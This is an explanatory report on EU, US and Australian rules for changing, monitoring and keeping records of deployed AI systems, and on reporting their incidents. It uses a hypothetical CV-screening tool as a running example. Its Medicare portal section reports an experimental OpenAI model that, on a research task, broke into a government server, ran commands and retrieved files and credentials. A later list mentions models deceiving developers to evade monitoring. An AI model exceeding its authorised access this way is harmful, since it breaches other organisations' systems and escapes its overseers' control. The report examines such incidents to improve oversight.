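- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

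The last of these looks most like a substantial modification, unless the vendor planned for it. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a change of software architecture as an example. The new cut-off is the easiest to plan for, because the vendor can test a range of cut-offs before release and block any setting outside that range. Whether the other two count as substantial modifications depends on how the first assessment described the system's purpose and which changes it allowed for.

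The recital is also broader than the definition, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires that compliance is actually affected. A company can't know whether an update affects compliance until it has tested the new version, so it should test every update before releasing it, including those it expects to be harmless.

For this test, the company needs to compare the two versions' decisions person by person, because their totals can match even when they wrongly reject different people. Suppose the old and new versions of the CV tool each wrongly reject 95 of 900 qualified applicants, but only 40 of those people are the same. The error rate is unchanged, but the new version rejects 55 qualified people whom the old version would have accepted. From the individual decisions, the company can check whether those 55 people have something in common.

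Ferrario shows why stable accuracy doesn't settle the question either. In his example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients by high or low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes who arrives, so the provider retrains the model every night for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy holds steady, but the explanations become useless to clinicians, and many of them no longer regard the system as the one that passed the assessment. The provider, which has sold the system to twelve institutions, insists that it is the same one.

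Ferrario proposes to define a system's identity by its function, the commitments it must meet (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and an overall score for how well it meets them. The score would have a few levels, like a car's safety rating. Small fluctuations within a level would change nothing, but a fall to a lower level would lead the provider to consider a new assessment. The hospital system would count as new because its commitments had changed, unless the provider had planned those changes in advance.

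The first two parts are a useful test because a provider can write them down before release and an assessor can compare them later. The overall score is riskier because Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one quality could be tolerable if the others remain high. A gain in accuracy might therefore conceal a loss of fairness, just as an F1 score can conceal poor recall. The Act's requirements apply separately, so a system that fails one of them doesn't comply, even if it does well on the rest. Separate limits for each metric would keep Ferrario's tolerance for small fluctuations without letting a gain in one metric make up for a failure in another.

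Small updates can also add up. If four successive updates each add half a percentage point to the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, that share rises from 10.6% to 12.6% and exceeds the company's 12% limit, although no single update looks important. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. The Australian proposal already included periodic reassessment. A company can itself guard against the problem by comparing each new version with the one originally assessed, as well as with its predecessor.

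The definition of substantial modification works least well when several systems depend on each other. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and two others use that estimate, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to set the threshold for ward alarms. The first provider recalibrates its model, following a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems were built around the old estimates, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. None of the three systems has undergone a substantial modification. Article 72's duty to analyse interactions may be the only rule that would reveal the problem, and only if the providers know of one another.

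Schnurr recommends that the definition of substantial modification normally exclude routine updates, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. The concern is reasonable, although technology companies would benefit from a narrow definition, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. The Commission is preparing guidelines on both substantial modification and monitoring, according to a document on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange information.

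The Act's transitional rules give companies a stronger reason not to improve a system. According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a company that lawfully sells a system before the high-risk duties begin can keep selling the same model without complying with them, as long as its design stays the same. A significant change in design makes all the duties apply. If the Melbourne company entered the EU market in 2027 and later discovered that its tool undervalued foreign degrees, it might lose this exemption by fixing the fault.

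### Approving changes in advance

The EU definition excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment, so a provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning ahead. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that keep learning after release, if the technical documentation describes the planned changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed the idea further. Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan along with their application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make the changes it describes without a new application. Congress put these plans on a statutory footing in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

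1. a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
2. a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results that a new version must achieve;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

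A similar plan for the CV tool might allow the company to retrain the model every three months on the latest twelve months of applications. Before each release, the company would have to test the new version on at least 566 fresh qualified applicants from each group. The new version would have to stay within the company's original limits, with the whole confidence interval for the gap below 5 points. If it failed, employers would keep using the old version. The plan would not cover a switch to a different language model, which would need separate consideration.

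The main difference from the EU is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, while most providers of systems on the EU's list, including recruitment tools, carry out their own conformity assessments. Schnurr points out that a provider can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. Under a plan to "retrain the model when necessary", almost any change would count as foreseen. The Commission could prevent this by treating a change as foreseen only if the plan specifies the tests for it and the results required.

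Even a good plan covers only the changes that somebody thought of. Ferrario considers it unrealistic to expect providers to anticipate every permissible change, especially for systems built on generative AI. A hospital could plan for annual retraining but have no plan for an epidemic. Companies will therefore always also need the ordinary route to a new assessment, and it should be quick enough that they don't leave a faulty system in use while they wait.

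### How much monitoring happens in practice

Most of the evidence comes from public records, which cover failures better than routine monitoring. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, searched reports of 480 AI incidents between 2020 and 2026 for signs of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. They found no evidence of it in 77.1% of cases. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents (5%). The rest became known through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. In 57.5% of cases somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, mostly in reaction to events.

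These figures don't measure breaches of Article 72, which did not yet apply to the systems involved. Mumtaz and colleagues also relied largely on keywords in incident reports, and journalists may not mention monitoring that took place. The incident database probably omits many problems that companies found and fixed before anyone else noticed, which would make internal monitoring look rarer than it is.

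Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others. This is weak evidence that monitoring improves compliance, because they judged compliance partly by how an incident was detected, so the two figures were bound to differ.

Medical devices provide a better test, since their manufacturers have worked under a regulator for decades. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the public records of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 9% of the records included a prospective study for monitoring the device after release. Some manufacturers may have done monitoring that the records left out, but doctors and patients had no way to tell.

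*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were linked to 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. The other 890 devices may also have faults, because a manufacturer that doesn't look for faults will have few reasons to recall anything. The early recalls suggest that monitoring should be most intensive in the first year, which neither Article 72 nor guardrail 4 requires.

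Hospitals, which are deployers, also check unevenly. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have made these checks. Small organisations that buy a finished tool would therefore find a monitoring duty for deployers hardest to meet, and would need the developer to supply the charts, the alarm limits and the instructions for reviewing a sample of cases.

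## Reporting incidents

Monitoring sometimes uncovers a problem that the developer and the deployer shouldn't settle between themselves. Suppose an update to the Melbourne company's CV-screening tool makes it reject almost everyone who has taken a long career break, most of whom are women. The Munich employer notices three weeks later. The two companies then have to work out whether the law requires a report, who must send it, to whom and by when. They also have to preserve the evidence while they fix the tool.

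### Is the event reportable?

At the Sydney employer, guardrail 8 would have covered this fault, since it asked deployers to report adverse incidents and significant failures. The EU's duty, in Article 73 of the AI Act, has a higher threshold. It applies to a "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
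- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only the item on fundamental rights could cover the CV tool. Rejecting people for career breaks may be indirect sex discrimination, which EU law forbids in recruitment unless the employer can justify it. A court might take years to decide that, so the company has to judge for itself whether anyone broke the law, and it has an obvious interest in finding that nobody did. The pattern here is stark, but a gap like the 5 points in the pre-release test, with a margin of error that included zero, would be much easier to dispute.

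The word "indirectly" matters because many high-risk systems advise people who then make the decision. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, together with a reporting template. One example in the guidance is a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose a treatment that harms the patient. The provider must report the incident even though the doctor made the decision.

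The definition excludes near misses because it requires harm. If a recruiter in Munich spotted the fault before the employer rejected anyone, Article 73 would not require a report, even though many other employers might be running the same update. Including near misses would give authorities earlier warning, but they would have many more reports to read.

Like the monitoring duty, Article 73 has little to apply to until December 2027.

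### Who reports, and to whom

Guardrail 8 required a report only to the developer, and none of the ten guardrails required anyone to notify the Australian government of an incident. The Sydney employer would have told the Melbourne company about the career breaks. The company could then have repaired the tool without any regulator learning how many people it had turned away, and the report would have done little for those people.

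In the EU, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) of the country where the incident happened. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The German authority should therefore hear from both the Melbourne company and the Munich employer, which makes it harder for either to understate the problem. If the employer can't reach the company, it takes over the company's reporting duty.

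Some products, such as medical devices, already have equivalent reporting rules. Their providers use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In California they report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to the new oversight office.

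Data protection law uses a different channel. Mumtaz and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours to notify its supervisory authority of a personal data breach. The duty falls on the organisation responsible for the data, and Australian privacy law takes a similar approach. These rules work only if the organisation knows about the breach.

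### How fast

Article 73 requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act also sets deadlines for these reports, and the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models has similar ones.

| Event | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
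| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also applies the two-day limit to a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. If the Melbourne company sold its faulty update across Europe, it might have two days to report instead of fifteen.

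The time limits in Article 73 run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, where applicable, from when the deployer does. A Munich employer that waited ten days to tell the Melbourne company about an incident could therefore leave it only five days to report. The company's contract should require the employer to notify it promptly. The Code's time limits start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

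Both EU texts let a company send an incomplete report and add to it later. Under the Code, the company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

California's Senate Bill 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The New York limit looks strict, but both laws cover only a few kinds of event. California's list, which New York's amended act closely follows, consists of:

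- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### Preserving the evidence

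A company that finds a dangerous fault will want to fix it at once, but this may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But before informing the authorities, the provider must not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The safest course for the Melbourne company is to stop using the faulty version of the CV tool and keep an exact copy of it, along with its settings, the applications it processed and the scores it gave them. The company can then send the first report and start the repair. If it retrained the model without keeping this evidence, an investigator might never find out whether the fault lay in the new training data or in the cut-off.

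The Code of Practice requires developers to keep records of a serious incident for at least five years. It also calls for a root cause analysis that includes the model's relevant inputs and outputs. A developer can provide these only if it stored them before it knew it would need them.

### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, and the government heard about it almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline of the delay, based on documents tabled in parliament.

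The model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement at length. According to the statement, the company had given the model the harmless research task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, and expected it to use published statistics.

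Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency Services Australia runs. There it ran commands on the server through the public reporting page, without needing a password. It also retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

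OpenAI's models also obtained data from state systems. In Victoria, they used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. In New South Wales, a model retrieved configuration data and logs through a public crime-mapping tool.

OpenAI did not notice any of this in June. In July another incident, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, led it to search the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

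Services Australia staff found the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

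| Stage | Dates (2026) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June – 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to the email | 12 August – 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10–19 September | 9 |

A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident could have shortened only the 29 days. Most of the delay came earlier, because OpenAI was not monitoring its internal models closely enough to notice one of them attacking a website. A duty to report therefore depends on a duty to monitor, which in this case needed to cover a model the company never meant to release.

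OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He now thought it was better to report with partial information.

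The email supports that view. After 29 days of preparation, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Waiting had not made the first report accurate, and Services Australia had lost a month in which it could have changed the credentials.

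Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. This is the main argument for placing the duty to report on developers, since a rule that relied on victims would fail whenever they were unaware of the breach.

Finding such incidents afterwards is expensive. In early October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its search, which used about 7,000 dedicated processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A smaller developer could not afford a search like that and would have to catch incidents as they happened.

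### Which rules would have required an earlier report?

OpenAI would have missed every numerical deadline described above if the reporting period had started on 12 August. But those deadlines apply only to reportable events, and the Medicare incident fits the existing definitions poorly.

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail 8 | None | No: OpenAI was both developer and user, so it would have reported to itself |
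| EU Article 73 | 27 August | No: the model was not a high-risk system on the EU market, and the known harm was too slight |
| EU Code of Practice | 17 August | Doubtful: the event resembles a serious cybersecurity breach, but OpenAI had not released the model |
| California's SB 53 | 27 August | Probably not: no death, injury, catastrophe or known deception of OpenAI |
| New York's RAISE Act | 15 August | Probably not, for the same reasons, and it takes effect only in January 2027 |

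The Code of Practice comes closest to covering the breach, because its category for cyberattacks doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But someone would still have to decide that the breach was "serious", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described its direct implications as minor. The EU's duties also apply only to models on the EU market, and this model never reached that market.

Reports under the Code go to the AI Office in Brussels, and Californian reports go to a state agency in Sacramento. Neither report would have gone directly to Services Australia, which needed to change its credentials. Australia would have depended on a foreign authority to recognise the report's importance and pass it on.

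A rule for this case would need a lower reporting threshold, such as any unauthorised access by a model to someone else's computer system. It would have to cover models in training as well as released ones, and require the developer to warn the affected organisation directly. The government would also need staff to read incident reports at night and at weekends.

### The rapid review

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review of the incident with the country's cyber security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review was to advise on reporting "obligations, thresholds, pathways, and systems". The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. It initially withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons, according to Information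 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

PM&C's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* finds that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also criticises the government's response. The government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for this kind of incident, and officials did not consider the wider implications early because they were unsure how new the incident was.

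Accepting a recommendation means different things depending on its wording. Some of the 18 call for action, such as strengthening the exchange of information with frontier developers. The ones on reporting and criminal law mostly ask the government to think:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, including of misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting in ways its developer did not intend) and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents.
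- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of supporting timely reports, including reports of near misses, for example by protecting those who make them.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to the criminal law. Besides penalties for egregious breaches, the options include a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) gives the wording of the last two. The third recommendation doesn't specify a number of days or a threshold of seriousness, so the government could accept it in full and still end up with a weak rule or none.

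Albanese went further the same day and announced that frontier AI companies would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly". This is one of six planned duties that will go into the same bill as the data centre standards, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, spoke of reporting that "occurs immediately", according to White. Neither "rapidly" nor "immediately" sets a deadline that a court could easily apply. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the planned laws.

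Recommendations 4 and 8 could work against each other. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion by searching its own records. A company that expects prosecution for what it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly or keep fewer records. The protections in recommendation 4 are modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rule, which restricts how officials may use information that companies volunteer about a cyber incident.

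Complete immunity would be too generous, since a careless developer could escape liability by reporting its own failure. It might be better to bar prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence, let them prove the case by other means, and punish late reporting separately. Companies may not resist a reporting duty itself, since both OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome one.

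### How often incidents lead to a visible report

Mumtaz and colleagues tried to measure reporting across many companies by studying 480 AI incidents. The monitoring figures in the previous section come from the same study. The researchers started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed those irrelevant to oversight after release, including deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes.

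They then used software to search the incident reports and accompanying data for evidence of compliance with nine provisions. These came from the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For each provision that applied, the software classed the incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

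The researchers found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents to which they judged that Article 73 applied. They classed 47 of the 480 incidents (9.8%) as non-compliant under at least two of the three frameworks.

Article 73 did not yet bind these companies, so the 82.9% figure, like the monitoring figures, is not a rate of lawbreaking. A formal report might also leave no public trace, because companies send such reports to authorities. Mumtaz and colleagues still need to compare their automated classifications with those of legal experts.

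The comparison between laws is weaker still, because the researchers treated missing information differently under each. They counted an incident as non-compliant with the AI Act if they found no sign of monitoring, but under the GDPR they put 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents in the category for insufficient evidence. The GDPR's much lower rate of non-compliance, 4.1%, may reflect this difference more than how companies behaved.

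Even once Article 73 applies to providers, researchers will face the same difficulty unless authorities publish information about the reports they receive. If authorities published annual totals by type of system, along with the time between each incident and its report, researchers could compare these figures with the incidents covered in the press. Authorities could do this without naming any company.

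## Keeping the records an outside assessor needs

An applicant disputing a rejection, or an investigator trying to find out why a system failed, depends on records that companies made before anyone complained. In Australia, guardrail 9 would have made those records compulsory. The EU AI Act divides the same duty between several articles, which require separate records of what a system is and how it has been used.

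### The six kinds of record in guardrail 9

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted organisations to keep "a range of records" about a high-risk system over its lifecycle, including:

- a general description of the system;
- its design specifications, with the test methods and results;
- a description of the datasets and their origin;
- an assessment of the human oversight measures;
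- a detailed description of the system's capabilities and limitations;
- the risk management processes and the organisation's measures against risks.

Organisations would have to give these records to the relevant authorities on request, and use them in the conformity assessment. The department had in mind regulators seeking documents within their own field, so an anti-discrimination regulator might have asked for the CV-screening tool's test results. A developer could also use the records to inform deployers. (Guardrail 9 contained the separate duty to disclose large training runs as well.)

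Rejected applicants would have had no right to see the records. Guardrail 7 would have required the employer to give them enough information to challenge the outcome, which could be much less than the records contain.

The public might have gained more from records of government systems. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and freedom of information, expected the lifecycle records to improve access to government-held information. But it warned that freedom of information law does not directly secure access to information held by a contractor. Someone asking how a welfare agency's system performed might learn that only the vendor has the test results.

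### Technical documentation and logs

The department described its list as "in keeping with" the AI Act and cited Article 12, which seems to be the wrong article. The European Commission's *Article 12* covers only logs, the automatic, time-stamped records of events while a system runs. The six items closely match the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what the technical documentation required by Article 11 must contain.

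| Guardrail 9 | Annex IV |
|---|---|
| General description | Point 1 |
| Design specifications and tests | Points 2(b) and 2(g) |
| Datasets and their origin | Point 2(d) |
| Human oversight | Point 2(e) |
| Capabilities and limitations | Point 3 |
| Risk management | Point 5 |
| No separate item | The system's version, planned changes, cybersecurity, the reasons for choosing the metrics, changes since release, the standards applied and the monitoring plan |

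The developer writes the technical documentation before release. It describes how the CV tool treats applicants in general, and an assessor uses it to judge whether the tool was fit to sell. Only a log can show what the tool did with one person's application on a particular day.

If a legislator had copied the department's list into a statute, Australia would have had a duty to keep documentation but no clear duty to keep logs. An attachment to the paper requires deployers to keep records "relevant to the system's deployment and use". That could include logs, but the Sydney employer might argue that a user manual and a list of trained recruiters were enough. A legislator who instead followed the citation to Article 12 would have required logs but left out the file on how the system was built.

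Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after release. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for those systems must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Melbourne company would have to work out for itself what its CV tool should record.

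### One entry in the log

The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, times and any changes that users make. For the CV tool, an entry from the Munich employer might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of scoring | 14 March 2028, 09:42:07 |
| System version | 3.2.1 |
| Input reference | M-48213 |
| Score | 61 |
| Threshold | 65 |
| Result | Not shortlisted |
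| Human action | Recruiter 07 confirmed the rejection at 16:05:31 without opening the CV |

The reference stands in for the applicant's name, and the employer keeps the list matching names to references separately. The threshold belongs in the entry because an employer may be able to change it. With a threshold of 60, the same score would have put this applicant on the shortlist.

### From a complaint to a test report

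In May 2028 the applicant complains that the tool undervalued her foreign degree. The two companies could trace the decision as follows:

1. The employer looks up her name and finds reference M-48213.
2. The log entry gives the version and a score four points below the threshold. It also reveals that the recruiter never opened her CV, so the tool effectively made the decision.
3. The employer sends the version number to the Melbourne company. The company's technical documentation describes 3.2.1 as a retrained version, released on 1 March, and includes a test report on it, dated 20 February and signed by the head of testing. Annex IV requires the version, and it requires signatures and dates on test reports.
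4. According to the report, the company tested 566 qualified applicants from each of its two groups and stayed within its limits. But only 14 of those 1,132 people had foreign degrees, and the tool wrongly rejected five of them. A tool with a true error rate of 10% for such people would reject five or more out of 14 only about 1% of the time.
5. The company takes its stored copy of version 3.2.1 and scores her CV again. The result is 61, which suggests that it has the right version and the right CV. It then replaces the degree with an equivalent German one, changes nothing else and gets 69.

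The fifth step is strong evidence that the foreign degree kept her off the shortlist. The test report alone would not have settled this, because it contains nothing about her and 14 people are too few to measure an error rate precisely. The log alone would have shown her score, but no sign that the tool had a problem with degrees like hers.

### If the version is missing

If the log entry has no version number, an assessor can't tell from the time of scoring whether the Munich employer was using version 3.2.1 or its predecessor, because the Melbourne company sent out its update in stages during March. Two test reports might then apply, and the company has a reason to give the assessor the more favourable one.

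An investigator might still identify which version was used by scoring the CV with both and seeing which one gives 61. That would work only if the company had kept both versions with their settings, the employer had kept the CV, and the two scores differed. If the log recorded only "not shortlisted", both versions might produce that result.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to state the system's version, but Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to record it, even in its minimum list for biometric systems. A regulator could argue that a log can't help to identify a substantial modification unless it records which version was running. That reading seems reasonable, but a company could dispute it.

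The Commission can't easily fill this gap by itself. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legislation database, the Commission can add items to Annex IV without a new law but can't do the same for Article 12. It must also write guidelines that cover Article 12 and could use them to recommend a version number, but guidelines aren't binding.

A version number may not be enough for a tool that relies on another firm's language model. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for such models, notes that suppliers change a model's weights, safety layers and built-in instructions after release. Deployers also change their prompts and the documents that a system consults. The log therefore needs to identify the underlying model, the instructions and the settings as well as the version of the CV tool. If the supplier has since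 withdrawn the model, nobody can score the CV again, and the log may be the best evidence left.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also write that organisations routinely deploy language models without keeping a traceable record of how the models produce their outputs. They don't establish how often this happens. They find that researchers have argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects.

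### How long companies must keep the records

| Record | Who keeps it | EU minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality management documents, any decisions by notified bodies, and the declaration of conformity | Provider | 10 years after release (Article 18) |
| Logs under the provider's control | Provider | 6 months (Article 19) |
| Logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | 6 months (Article 26(6)) |

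The ten-year retention period described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* starts when the provider puts the system on the market or into service. For software that changes every few months, it is safest to keep each version's documents for ten years after that version's release.

The logs must be kept for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* also requires the period to be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with their own record-keeping rules must keep the logs as part of the records those rules require, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute.

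The July 2026 amendments did not change these periods but postponed the logging duty along with the other high-risk rules, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* shows.

The gap between six months and ten years could cause many complaints to fail. The Munich applicant complained after two months. If she had waited eight months, the Melbourne company would still have had the test report for version 3.2.1, but the employer might have deleted the only record that connected her to that version. For recruitment, an appropriate retention period should be at least as long as the time an applicant has to bring a discrimination claim. Article 19 arguably requires this already, since any developer of recruitment software can foresee such claims, but a fixed rule would be easier to enforce.

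Deleting old logs also weakens monitoring. Before deleting individual entries, a company should save the totals for each score band and group, which it needs to calculate the population stability index.

Each company has to keep only the logs it controls. If the Munich employer runs the tool on its own servers, the employer has the log and the Melbourne company has the test reports. Neither Article 19 nor guardrail 9 requires the two companies to use matching version numbers, so their contract should require this and specify how the employer will hand over log entries when someone complains.

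The EU's AI Office can order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, but only for systems the Office supervises directly, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An order can't recover records the company has already deleted.

Guardrail 9 sets no minimum period for keeping records. "Over its lifecycle" could allow a company to destroy all its records on the day it withdraws a system, even though people the system rejected in its last month may not have complained yet.

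### The simplified form for smaller companies

The Australian department recognised that record-keeping could be a major burden, especially on small and medium-sized companies. It suggested that these smaller companies might write less detailed documentation, as in the EU.

Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, these companies may present the Annex IV information in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission has to create. Companies that choose this option must use the official form, and notified bodies must accept it. The July 2026 amendments extended the option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by ACT, an industry association that had lobbied for lighter duties. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that companies that have just outgrown the limits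 for small and medium-sized businesses face similar administrative burdens.

However, a developer's size is a poor guide to how many people its system affects. If the Melbourne company had 40 employees and sold its tool to 200 employers as large as the Sydney one, the tool would reject 3.6 million applications a year. The simplified form could reasonably require shorter descriptions of hardware and software architecture, but it should still require the version history and the signed test reports, since the Munich complaint would have failed without them. The form doesn't affect the duty to log, which is the same for companies of every size.

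### Standards for logging

Article 12 leaves so much open that developers will depend on technical standards for the details. The main international project is ISO/IEC 24970. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. An information model specifies what a log entry contains and how its parts relate, which would help companies read each other's logs.

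Voting on ISO/IEC's draft standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), ended in February 2026. The standard had reached its final draft by June, according to Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that Germany plans to adopt it as a European standard too.

European standards bodies are also writing EN 18229-1, which they intend for use under the AI Act. VDE, a German engineering association, reports that the draft covers how to choose the events to log, what developers and deployers need for monitoring, and what to put in the instructions for use. The draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users. It also refers to ISO/IEC 24970. BSI, the British standards body, released its version, *BS EN 18229-1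 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May 2026.

Leon Smith notes that neither standard was final in June, and the EU would still have to cite them before companies could rely on them to show compliance.

In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency has published practical guides, which grew out of a trial with twelve high-risk systems from Spanish companies (AESIA, 2025). Its *Records guide* covers logs, and its *Technical documentation guideline* covers preparing and retaining the file. The agency stresses that the guides aren't binding and planned to update them after the July 2026 amendments. A company that wants to start before the standards arrive could reasonably use the guides, as long as it expects to revise its log format later.

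### How much data the logs contain

The CV tool might record ten events for each application, including its arrival, the extraction of the text, the score and the recruiter's decision. If each event takes 2 KB, a year at the Sydney employer produces:

24,000 applications × 10 events × 2 KB = 480,000 KB, or about 480 MB

Ten years of these logs would fit on a cheap memory stick, so the employer doesn't need to delete them after six months to save space.

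A popular chatbot is very different. With 100 million conversations a day at 10 KB each, it produces:

100,000,000 × 10 KB = 1,000,000,000 KB, or about 1 TB a day

Article 12 wouldn't normally apply to a general chatbot, but the chatbot's developer would still need records to investigate a serious incident. Six months of conversations would take up about 183 TB.

A large AI company can store 183 TB without much trouble, but searching records at scale is expensive. OpenAI's search after the Medicare portal incident covered about 270 times that much data.

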